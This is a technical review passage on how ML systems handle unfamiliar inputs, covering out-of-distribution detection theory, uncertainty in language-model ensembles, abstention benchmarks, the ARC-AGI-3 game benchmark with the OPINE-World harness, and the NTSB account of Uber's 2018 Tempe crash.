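Better ensembles might overcome some of these failures, but others follow from the task itself. An input is **out-of-distribution** if it comes from a different source than the training data. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask when a system that trains only on familiar inputs can learn to reject out-of-distribution ones.

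A model trained only on familiar inputs can't learn the best rule for detecting unfamiliar ones if the two kinds may overlap. Suppose that familiar inputs are numbers spread evenly from 0 to 10 and unfamiliar ones are spread evenly from 8 to 12. The number 9 could be either. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best rule accepts 9 as familiar when unfamiliar inputs make up less than 2/7 (about 29%) of the total, and rejects it otherwise. The training data contain no unfamiliar inputs, so they give no information about this share, and no single rule is best for every share.

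A learner can also fail to detect unfamiliar inputs when they never overlap with familiar ones. Suppose there are a million possible inputs, and all but one are familiar. After 1,000 training examples, at least 999,000 inputs remain unseen, and the learner can't identify the unfamiliar one among them. If it rejects them all, it rejects nearly every familiar input too. More data would eventually reveal the unfamiliar input here, but not if the number of possible inputs were infinite.

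Fang and colleagues prove that a detector built from a standard neural network can learn to handle every separated case only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photos meet this condition, but even a CIFAR-10 photo has 3,072 color values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible photos has about 7,400 digits, and a guarantee that depends on it has little practical value. A more useful result in the paper applies when the number of possible familiar sources is finite. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each familiar source, a single rule comes close to the lowest possible error on that source and on every unfamiliar source that might accompany it.

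*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthened the negative result and found more cases in which detection works. If all we know is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs are separated, no method can guarantee an error rate below α(1 − α), where α is the share of unfamiliar inputs. When α is 10%, this limit is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error rate of a system that accepts everything. The proof also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever a set of rules is simple enough for ordinary classification and contains a rule that separates the two kinds of input perfectly.

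The positive results depend on stronger assumptions. Suppose unfamiliar inputs always lie more than 1 unit away from every familiar one. The learner can then accept anything within 1 unit of a training example and reject the rest, and it will never accept an unfamiliar input. If the familiar inputs are numbers between 0 and 10, this rule accepts all of them once each of the ten unit intervals contains an example. If they could cover a range of any length, the rule still works eventually, but no one can say in advance how many examples it needs. Earlier theory ruled out more cases because it required a limit on the number of examples that could be set in advance.

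| What is known about familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Can a learner succeed with enough data? | Can anyone set the amount in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| They are separated | No | No |
| They are separated by a known minimum distance | Yes | If the size of the familiar region has a known limit |
| They are separated, and the density of either kind varies smoothly to a known degree | Yes | If the size of the familiar region has a known limit |
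| They are separated, and the familiar region has no holes or dents | No, with two or more dimensions | No |
| As in the row above, and familiar inputs do not pile up on the region's edge | Yes | No |

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and standard tests have these helpful properties. But someone must know the minimum distance or the degree of smoothness beforehand, and training data alone can't establish either. The theorems also show that a detector that uses only the inputs can't signal a change in a missing variable when that change doesn't affect the inputs. When the new tenant moves the second switch of the staircase lamp, the first switch is still either up or down, so the new inputs overlap completely with the old ones.

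### What detectors measure

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that most detectors do not measure whether an input comes from a new source. One common type checks whether the network's internal features for an input are far from those of its training examples. Another checks whether the network is unsure which label to choose. An input from a new source can have features close to those of the training examples and a label the network is sure of.

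Training does not push a network to learn features that don't help with its task. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats, and a feature-based detector scored an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. They then estimated the best that any detector could do with a given network's features by training a simple classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar examples, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones. Even with the largest network they tested, the classifier's error was more than 5% on a difficult set of unfamiliar photos. They call such errors irreducible, but the classifier could only draw a straight boundary through the features, so a more flexible one might do better.

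Detectors based on label uncertainty fail for a different reason, because a network can be uncertain about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones. A photo that contains both a desk and a lamp may be an ordinary training photo, but a network that must choose one label is uncertain about it. Li and colleagues set detectors for 14 image networks to accept 95% of familiar photos, and on average the detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. A language network that judged whether one sentence follows from another was 96% accurate on the kind of text it was trained on. Its detectors, also set to accept 95% of familiar examples, accepted more than 92% of the examples from two other collections.

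They then tested several proposed solutions:

- **Training on outliers.** They trained a network to be unsure about a set of unrelated pictures. It became better at detecting most kinds of unfamiliar object, but its accuracy on altered pictures of familiar objects fell by more than 10%.
- **An extra label for anything else.** A network learned "keyboard", "porcupine" and a third label for unfamiliar things, with cups and skyscrapers as examples. It gave the third label to bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not reliably to hamsters and mice.
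- **Epistemic uncertainty.** As they gave a classifier more photos of airplanes, dogs and trucks, it became more certain of its weights and worse at detecting other things.

The last result supports Li and colleagues' broader argument that epistemic uncertainty and unfamiliarity are different, since unlimited familiar data would eliminate epistemic uncertainty but unfamiliar objects would still exist. Epistemic uncertainty does vanish for their classifier, because the data eventually determine its weights. But it remains for Young's hidden bit, where unlimited data from one input leave the other completely uncertain. Even there, the uncertainty is only about which listed outcome will occur, just as a classifier can be uncertain between "cat" and "dog" without having "airplane" as a possible label.

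Estimating how common an input is among the training data does not solve the problem either. Suppose that familiar inputs follow a bell curve centered on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Among familiar inputs, a value near −2 is less than a quarter as common as one near 1. But −2 is about 400 times as likely to come from the familiar source as from the unfamiliar one, while 1 is equally likely to come from either. A detector that flags rare values would therefore flag −2 before 1, even though 1 is more likely to be unfamiliar. Choosing correctly requires some information about the unfamiliar inputs.

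*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes its findings as complementary to this argument, but attributes one apparent failure to a benchmark that mistakenly included a class from the network's training among its unfamiliar pictures. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. Correcting benchmarks may therefore resolve some published failures, but it does not help a network distinguish dogs from cats if its features are the same for both.

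### Ensembles of language models

Disagreement also shrinks as language models grow, but slowly. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compares the next-word predictions of similar models on web text from August 2026, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. It divides each model's avoidable error into a part that differs between models, which averaging their predictions removes, and a part they share, which remains. If the right probability for a word is 90% and every model gives it 50%, the models share the whole error, so measuring their disagreement would not reveal it.

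Both parts of the avoidable error shrank as the models grew. For a tenfold increase in size, disagreement fell by about 17–37%, depending on the model family, while the shared error fell by about 32–53%. Disagreement therefore revealed a larger share of the avoidable error in larger models, which is more encouraging than the collapse in image networks. However, the size of the shared error depends on how predictable the text is, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues can estimate only as a range.

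They define avoidable error relative to the best prediction from the preceding text. If the next word depends on something that is not in the text, they treat the resulting uncertainty as unavoidable, just as the second switch appears as noise in the lamp's record.

Models in the ensemble disagreed more on specialized material such as chess games, musical notation and formal proofs than on ordinary web text. This disagreement could serve as a sign of unfamiliarity, but models also disagree more about hard-to-predict words in ordinary text. Models that shared more of their training before separating disagreed less, so an ensemble that saves compute by varying only the last stage of training will understate the uncertainty.

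### Recognizing a name

Running several large language models for every answer takes a lot of computation, so a signal inside a single model would be more practical. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found one in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated the model's calculations with a large set of features, each tending to respond to one recognizable thing, and traced how the features affect one another.

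When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "basketball". When the question is about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it declines to answer. Lindsey and colleagues explain the difference as follows:

1. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question.
2. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group and allow the model to respond.
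3. An unfamiliar name does not activate the "known answer" features, so the default remains and the model declines.

To test this account, Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, and the model replied that he plays chess, which shows that the features influence the answer. The account covers only some of the model's behavior, and they say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

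Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found similar signals in Google's Gemma 2 models (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). Some internal features responded to familiar athletes, films, cities and songs, and others to unfamiliar ones. Strengthening the features for unfamiliar names made a chat model refuse questions about well-known subjects, while strengthening those for familiar names made it invent facts about unknown ones. They had identified the features in a version of the model without chat training, so training a model to decline questions may use a distinction it has already learned from predicting text.

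A language model can recognize a name without recalling the facts it needs to answer a question about it. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. They suggest that his familiar name suppressed the model's default refusal, even though it could not recall a suitable paper. Image features have a similar problem. The signal separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but the user needs to know whether the model can answer the question.

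The signal also depends little on what is missing. "Can't answer" would be equally suitable for questions about an invented athlete, a real violinist who never appeared in the training data, and a politician elected last week. Like a catch-all label, it lets the model express ignorance in the weaker sense defined at the start of this report. If asked who taught the violinist, the model may also represent the question itself, which would make the teacher's name a known unknown. But the refusal contains no hypothesis about who the teacher was, and it can't reveal a relevant question that nobody asked.

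### Declining to answer

Many questions contain only familiar names but have no good answer. AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests whether language models decline such questions. Its 20 datasets cover several kinds of problem, including unknown answers, missing details, false assumptions and outdated information. For example, a word problem might ask how long a journey takes without giving the speed. A model should point out that the speed is missing, and it fails if it makes one up.

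None of the 20 models in the study solved the problem of knowing when to abstain from answering, and larger models were little better than smaller ones. Additional training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where such training usually improves answers. Carefully written instructions helped but did not remove the weakness. Newer models have replaced the ones in the study, so its figures do not measure how well the models of late 2026 perform.

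One possible cause is that developers train reasoning on problems that have answers. A model that always attempts a solution then scores well, much as Kalai and colleagues argued that ordinary tests reward guessing. The familiar-name mechanism would not prevent this error, because nothing in the word problem is unfamiliar. To detect the missing information, the model has to represent what the solution requires and check whether the question includes it. A model that outputs a request for the speed has identified a specific missing quantity, which is more than a general sign of unfamiliarity. But the speed is still a known unknown, since the model already has a term for it.

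### Training on new facts

Developers often fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers, some of which contain facts new to the model. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of such facts on PaLM 2, a Google model that is now several generations old, using simple questions about people, places and works. They sampled the model's answers to estimate which facts it could already recall, then fine-tuned it on sets with different proportions of known and unknown facts.

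The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. As it learned the unknown facts, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including some about facts it had known before. This increase in wrong answers was roughly proportional to the number of unknown examples it had learned. Stopping training early avoided most of the increase, because by then the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones.

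One explanation is that the unknown examples teach the model to answer whether or not it can recall the fact. If so, fine-tuning might weaken the link between recognition and refusal that Lindsey and colleagues later described, but the experiment did not examine the model's internal features. It also measured wrong answers rather than the model's confidence, so it only indirectly supports the claim that new facts make models overstate what they know.

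In a further test, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the unknown examples with "I don't know". The fine-tuned model then answered fewer questions, but got a larger share of them right. To write these labels, the researchers first had to identify the unknown facts themselves, which they could do only because they already had a list of questions with the correct answers.

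## Interactive experiments: learning the rules of unfamiliar games

None of the networks in the last three sections could choose what to observe next. A system that can act can try something new and see what happens, so researchers can test how well it discovers rules by giving it a game without explaining how it works. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, has 135 small games of this kind. Players know which keys are available, but they must play to find out what the keys do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes this as a test of dealing with "unknown unknowns".

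Each game is a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, players can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and the game changes only when they act. In the game ft09, for example, clicking a square changes it to the next color in a fixed sequence, and players complete a level by giving every square the color that a neighboring pattern indicates. In later levels, a click also changes some of the surrounding squares. The designers used no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so players can rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and purposeful movement.

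Every game has at least six levels, and the first is deliberately easy. The designers kept a game only if at least two first-time players completed it, so they could include games that most players failed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, 145 of which (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried r11l completed it, but only 2 of 14 completed bp35.

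### How the score works

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* compares the number of actions a system takes with the number that a typical first-time player needed. For each completed level,

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

where h is the median human player's number of actions and a is the system's. An unfinished level scores zero. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Suppose a system completes the first five levels of a six-level game but takes twice as many actions as the median player. Each of those levels earns 0.25, and their weights add up to 15 out of 21, so the game score is 0.25 × 15/21, or about 18%.

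Only actions that affect the game count toward the score. A system can reason for hours or simulate thousands of moves in a program without losing points, so the score measures how much it learns from each observation, not how much computation it uses. Exploratory actions count, but the human baseline includes them too, because the human players did not know the rules either.

### Results from March to September 2026

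A language model needs a harness to play these games, which is software that passes each grid to the model, stores its notes and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two kinds. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

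| Model | Date | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The March figure includes a later correction. The Decoder reported 0.25% for Opus 4.6 at launch, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.37%. ARC Prize originally compared systems with the second-best human player on each level, then switched to the median player in April. ARC Prize published the Opus 4.8 score in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and both Astra scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

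The two columns measure different things. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's comparable score is 62.7%. Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when the model's reasoning effort was set to "none". In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that retaining GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing its history similarly raised its score.

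Much of the failure under the Standard harness may therefore come from losing discoveries rather than from being unable to make them. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) reports some support for this from records of Astra playing the public games. Under the Standard harness, Astra later drifted away from 55 of the 221 rules it had correctly recognized, compared with 4 of 132 with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter records contain less evidence of what Astra had understood, so the comparison is only suggestive.

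A harness can also contain knowledge that its designers gained from the games, so ARC Prize keeps results from specially designed harnesses off its official leaderboard. With a harness from researchers at Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. The designers had worked with a few of the public games and had not seen the rest.

### A written theory, a program and a table

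Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, describe a harness that makes the search for missing rules explicit. It uses a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, and keeps three kinds of record about each game:

- **Written hypotheses** hold ideas that are still too vague to program, such as a suspicion that an object's color matters, along with rejected explanations and open questions.
- **A Python program** turns the grid into a list of objects, predicts what each action will do to them and predicts which actions will complete the level.
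- **A table of observed effects** counts what has happened to each type of object after each action.

After every move, the system compares the program's prediction with the result. If they differ, it abandons its current plan and may collect a few more observations. The language model then rewrites the program until it reproduces all the moves recorded so far, except for details the comparison can ignore, such as a timer display. Once it does, the system can use the program to search for a winning sequence of moves.

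Trying such a sequence is useful even when it fails, because it exposes an error in a rule that matters for winning. In the game sp80, the system predicted that filling three cups would complete a level. It filled all three at once and nothing happened, so it discarded that hypothesis. But a plan can only test rules that the program already contains. If the program has no term for a button's effect, no plan will depend on pressing that button. The table of effects is meant to fill this gap.

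### When the same action gives different results

The games are deterministic, so the same action in exactly the same situation always has the same result. Suppose the player presses "right" ten times, and the character moves six times and stays put four times.

| Situation | Character moves | Character stays put |
|---|---|---|
| All ten presses | 6 | 4 |
| Next cell is open | 6 | 0 |
| Next cell is a wall | 0 | 4 |

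If the system records only the type of object and the action, its data contain only the first row. A model that allowed for chance could assign a 60% probability to moving and attribute the variation to noise, as the workshop model did with its glued joints. But in a deterministic game, mixed results must mean that the description of the situation is incomplete. Because the system chooses its own moves, this evidence does not have the flaw of the trader's log, in which a hidden cause influenced both the action and the result.

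Courtis and colleagues measure the mixture with entropy. For each combination of object type, action and context, they first estimate the probability of each effect e:

q(e) = (C(e) + 1) / (n + m)

Here C(e) is the number of times the effect has occurred in this combination, n is the total number of observations and m is the number of different effects seen anywhere in the game, with a minimum of two. Adding 1 leaves some probability for an effect that has not occurred yet. The uncertainty is then

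η = −Σ q(e) log q(e) / log m

which is 1 when all effects are equally likely and approaches 0 when one effect is nearly certain. For the ten presses, with two possible effects, the probabilities are 7/12 and 5/12 and η is 0.98. Once the record distinguishes open cells from walls, η is 0.54 for the six presses toward an open cell and 0.65 for the four toward a wall. The average, weighted by the number of presses, is 0.59. It does not reach zero because ten observations are still few.

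A high η can also mean that the system has hardly tried an action. After a single press, η would be 0.92. Courtis and colleagues rank the combinations by n × η to find where a distinction is most likely to be missing. This product is 9.8 for the ten mixed presses and 0.9 for the single press.

The ranking does not identify what is missing. It could be a variable, such as whether a wall blocks the way. The system may have treated two kinds of object as one, such as a block that slides and one that never moves. The effect may also depend on an earlier event that is no longer visible, or the program may have misread the grid.

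### Searching for the missing variable

OPINE-World takes the three combinations with the highest n × η and looks for variables that would split their results. Some candidates come from a fixed list that includes the object's properties, the types of objects around it and the part of the object that the player clicked. The language model can also define a new variable by writing a short function, such as one that returns "true" when the cell to the right contains a wall.

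The system checks a proposed variable from the fixed list against the recorded moves. It accepts the variable only if it lowers η by at least 0.05 and at least one of the resulting groups has three or more observations, with the same effect in at least 95% of them. The wall variable passes easily, since it lowers η by 0.39. A useless variable that split the ten presses into two groups of five, each with three moves and two failures, would not lower η at all.

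Unlike the theories of awareness growth, OPINE-World includes a source of new possibilities. The counts indicate that a variable is missing, and the list and the language model provide candidates for it. If the true variable is not among these candidates, the results stay mixed, and the system has evidence of a missing variable but no specific hypothesis about it.

The opposite error is to accept a variable that does not matter. Suppose an irrelevant variable is true for three of the ten presses. There is a one in five chance that all three had the same result, and the variable would then pass the test, whichever result it was. With many candidates and few observations, accidental matches are likely. Further play can expose them, because an irrelevant variable will not keep separating the results.

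For variables that the language model invents, a separate check requires consistent results in each group with enough observations. The system then calculates the remaining uncertainty in each group as 1 − s/(n + 1), where s is the count of the most common effect. The uncertainty is 0.14 for open cells and 0.20 for walls, so the language model choosing the next move can treat "right" as understood and try something else. That model also receives a list of situations that have appeared in the game but it has never tested.

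### What the table added

On the 25 public games, the complete system raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 1.5% to 78.40%.

| System | Score | Games completed | Levels completed (of 183) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 1.5% | – | – |
| OPINE-World without the table of effects | 58.16% | 12 | 126 |
| OPINE-World | 78.40% | 20 | 160 |

Removing the table lowered the score by 20.24 points, so most of the improvement came from the rest of the system. The table mattered much more in some games, raising the score from 5% to 100% on wa30 and from 0% to 62% on g50t. Scores were higher with the table in fifteen games, the same in nine and lower in one.

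Without the table, the system often kept rearranging things it already understood. In cn04, it failed to model a button properly and kept trying new ways to dock the same shapes together. No combination of familiar moves could reveal the missing rule, and the system had still not succeeded after more than 900 actions.

Random exploration did not solve this problem. Courtis and colleagues tested a version without the table that sometimes replaced its plan with a move toward a random object. After 400 actions per game, it scored 39%, compared with 53% for the same version without the random moves and 66% for the full system.

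The full system failed to complete five games. Its lowest scores were 2.6% on bp35, which most human players also failed, and 4.2% on lf52. The table made little difference to either score. In tr87, the system used moves to investigate an uncertainty unrelated to the goal. The table ranks effects by how uncertain they are, but it does not estimate how valuable a discovery would be. The explorers in decision theory also needed to know that value. In the one game where the table appeared to do harm, the cause was a context reset followed by a planning error.

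These results come from one pair of runs per game, and a single game could use up to 2 billion tokens. They are not directly comparable with ARC Prize's official scores. The games are public, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* notes that developers report such scores themselves. The 1.5% baseline matches the figure ARC Prize announced for Opus 4.8, but Courtis and colleagues calculated their baseline from the public games, while ARC Prize's policy is to score models on unpublished ones.

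Other systems have since done better on the public games. Schema, another harness that builds executable models, completed 49 of 50 runs, partly with newer language models. Astra completed all 25 games with the Provider Adapter, which preserves reasoning but does not add a table of effects. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and developed its own shorthand for them, so a strong enough model may keep track of some of the same information without an explicit table.

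### What the language model already knew

The language model suggests most of the hypotheses in OPINE-World, and it was trained on text about many games. Liu and colleagues found that players sometimes recognized a rule before it first took effect. This happened for 4.0% of the rules recognized by people, 7.3% of those recognized by OPINE-World, and between 9% and 11% of those recognized by two other harnesses, VISTA and Schema. One agent compared lf52 to peg solitaire, and another compared ft09 to Lights Out, an electronic puzzle in which pressing a light also switches its neighbors. A player who knows Lights Out would test early on whether a click changes the surrounding squares.

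Prior knowledge alone does not explain the 78.40% score, since Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5% with the same knowledge and a simpler harness. But no one has measured how much prior knowledge contributed, and Courtis and colleagues used a single language model in all their main experiments. Running the same harness with several models would help measure this, as would testing on games whose rules contradict ordinary experience. Liu and colleagues recommend such games for future benchmarks.

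The models' training data may also have included the benchmark itself. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier version of ARC-AGI, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's numbering of colors, although the prompt had not mentioned it. Courtis and colleagues blocked access to the internet and to the games' source code during play, but this could not remove what the model they tested had already learned. That model scored very low without the harness, so it had probably not simply memorized solutions to the public games.

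### Curiosity and noise

In the summer of 2025, ARC Prize held a competition with an early version of the benchmark. The winning entry scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It trained a small network to predict which actions would change the picture and tried those first. The runner-up scored 6.71% by keeping a map of every grid it had seen. Both avoided wasted moves, but neither looked for a rule that would explain the results.

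A more general method, which Deepak Pathak and colleagues made popular in 2017, rewards a system for reaching situations that it predicts badly. This encourages it to leave familiar places, where its predictions are already good. But random events are always hard to predict, so a system exploring a maze may stop forever at a screen that shows random pictures. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. Pathak and colleagues reduced it by ignoring changes that are unrelated to the system's own actions, but this does not help if the system can change the pictures itself, for example with a remote control.

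Other methods train several models and look for situations where their predictions disagree. Suppose a game has two levers that each open a door half the time. The first works at random, while the second works only when a lamp is lit, but the models have no variable for the lamp.

| Measure | Random lever | Lever that depends on the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Stays at 1 bit per pull | 1 bit per pull until the lamp is added |
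| Disagreement among models without the lamp | Falls toward 0 | Falls toward 0 |
| OPINE-World's η | Stays near 1 | Near 1 until the lamp is added |

An agent that explores where its models disagree stops testing the noisy lever, but it also stops testing the informative one, because all the models learn the same 50% forecast. An agent guided by prediction error or η keeps testing both. OPINE-World would therefore keep searching for a variable to explain the random lever. It avoids this problem only because the games contain no randomness, and Courtis and colleagues say that a version for random environments would need major changes.

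OPINE-World differs from curiosity based on prediction error mainly in that, after a surprise, it tries to split the results with a new variable. If the lamp separates the second lever's successes from its failures, the uncertainty drops. No variable separates the first lever's results for long. When the search fails, the lever may be random, or the right variable may not be among the candidates.

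### How people explore

Liu and colleagues asked people to think aloud while playing the 25 public games. They analyzed 144 completed games from 64 participants, containing nearly 137,000 actions, and compared them with 119 games that agents completed using VISTA, Schema or OPINE-World.

| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which the player described a rule without exact details | 50.0% | 14.3% |
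| Games with an analogy to something outside the game | 25.7% | 21.8% |
| Information-seeking actions that tested a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Information-seeking actions without any hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| Wrong conclusions about a rule | 15 | 593 |
| Share of those conclusions later corrected | 73% | 76% |

People and agents used about the same share of their information-seeking actions to test hypotheses, but people were much more likely to try something just to see what would happen. One participant in lf52 said they didn't know what some new purple objects were, clicked on them, and then tried making a green object jump over them. Exploration like this can uncover a rule the player hadn't thought of. Some of the gap may come from how Liu and colleagues classified the actions, because 35.5% of the agents' information-seeking actions combined several purposes, compared with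 0.1% of people's.

People and agents also expressed ignorance differently. People said 79 times that they did not understand a rule and offered no explanation, while agents did so 29 times. When they did not know a level's goal, people had at least one candidate in mind in 36 of 57 cases, and agents had one in 79 of 83. People were more willing to leave a rule or goal unexplained, which represents the unknown only in the weaker sense. Agents usually had a specific hypothesis they could test, but it might be wrong.

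Agents write out their reasoning in detail, while people do not say everything they believe, so researchers can find more errors in the agents' reasoning. The much larger number of wrong conclusions among agents therefore does not show that they understood the games less well. The comparison included only players who had completed the game, so it provides no evidence about those who got stuck. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made many of the classifications. The researchers checked samples and found that 97 of 100 judgments about recognized rules and all 30 judgments about action purposes were correct.

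### Testing the model instead of the score

A system can complete a level despite misunderstanding some of the rules, as long as its plan does not depend on them. A more direct test would let the system explore an environment and then check what it learned. Archana Warrier and colleagues designed WorldTest on this principle. According to Liu and colleagues, WorldTest separates exploration from later tasks that require the system to use its model. The related benchmark, AutumnBench, includes both hidden states and random outcomes, so a system cannot assume that inconsistent results mean its model is missing a variable.

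Courtis and colleagues ran a similar test on one game, g50t. They gave several versions of their system the same record of 757 actions and had each write a program to explain it. They tested the programs' predictions on 100,000 new moves from random play.

| Version | New moves predicted exactly |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 84% |
| Without the table of effects | 72% |
| Without the written hypotheses | 67% |

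All the versions had the same evidence, so the differences came from how they interpreted it. The ranking is uncertain because each version had only five runs and the results varied widely between runs. Even the complete system got about one move in six wrong, although it had checked its programs against the record. More than one set of rules can fit the same record, as with the trader's log.

The version without written hypotheses also accepted more new variables, an average of 2.4 per run compared with 0.8. Its lower accuracy suggests that some of those variables separated the recorded results without capturing a real rule. In a further test, live play of g50t, the version with written hypotheses completed the first three levels in an average of 217 actions, compared with 438 for the version without them. Keeping a record of rejected explanations apparently helped the system avoid starting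 over.

### Fewer unknown rules, more open questions

Liu and colleagues identified 320 rules that players need to complete the 25 public games, or about 13 per game. The designers fixed these rules in advance, so every lasting discovery leaves one fewer to find. But no one tells players how many rules there are, so they can't use this to measure their progress.

The number of questions the player can ask often grows. A game with three types of object and five keys has 15 effects to learn, and adding a variable for whether the next cell is blocked doubles this to 30. In the earlier example, the same variable reduced η from 0.98 to 0.59, so the player was less uncertain even though there were more questions. Some of the new questions may be urgent. A player who has learned that walls block movement has a reason to ask whether every kind of wall does, and whether anything can remove one.

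Courtis and colleagues found that the average η across a whole game can also rise when a new level introduces unfamiliar interactions or when a revised program regroups old observations. A falling average did not always mean that the system was closer to winning, because the remaining uncertainty might concern the one rule it needed. Knowing the rules is not always enough to finish a level. In levels where Liu and colleagues could tell when a player had recognized every main rule, people needed another 95 actions on average and agents needed 49. Part of that effort went into working out how to combine the rules.

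### What the games leave out

The designers gave the games features that make discovery easier and that the real world lacks. Nothing changes until the player acts, the same move always has the same effect in the same situation, and the game confirms when a level is complete. Players can restart a level after a mistake, so a bad experiment only lowers their score. OPINE-World relies on several of these features, especially when it treats mixed results as proof that its description is incomplete.

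Human testing also limited what the games could contain. If fewer than two of about ten testers completed a game, its developer revised it or ARC Prize left it out. In every game that remained, at least two ordinary players took less than half an hour to discover or work around the rules needed to win. A game could not have passed if winning required finding a cause that almost nobody would think of, or one that takes years of observations to notice.

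## Deployed systems: rare situations met by driverless cars

A driverless car can't start over after a mistake, and the road changes whether or not the car acts. Driving provides an unusually good record of how deployed systems handle situations their designers did not prepare them for, because companies count the miles their cars drive and government agencies investigate serious crashes. One investigation traces, almost moment by moment, what a car's software predicted before the car hit and killed a pedestrian.

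### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running an experimental driving system developed by a division of Uber was travelling at about 45 mph through Tempe, Arizona, with an operator in the driver's seat. A 49-year-old woman was walking her bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, obtained the system's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the system classified her and the path it predicted she would take.

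The system classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the typical goal of its class. For example, the system assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object, so it treated the object as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the system predicted a new path without using the object's earlier positions.

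| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
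| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At a normal walking pace, a person covers nearly 8 meters in 5.6 seconds, about the width of two lanes. The sensors detected the woman throughout, but each time the system relabeled her, it discarded the earlier positions that would have shown she was steadily crossing the road. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around what it treated as a stationary object, but by 1.2 seconds it no longer could.

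By then, avoiding the woman required harder braking than Uber's settings allowed. The system also delayed braking for one second, which Uber had programmed it to do because false alarms might otherwise cause violent maneuvers. After that second, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because Uber had designed it not to brake hard when that would only soften a collision. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors.

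### Who did not know

The system had a label for pedestrians, and if it had consistently classified the woman as one, it might have predicted from her speed that she would cross. But it could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. That goal was an unknown unknown for the system because it had no specific hypothesis for it.

Uber's staff knew that pedestrians cross outside crosswalks. Operators practiced for it with motorized dummies on a closed course, and several told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Despite this experience, the program did not include crossing the road as a possible goal for these pedestrians, because engineers had to add that goal themselves.

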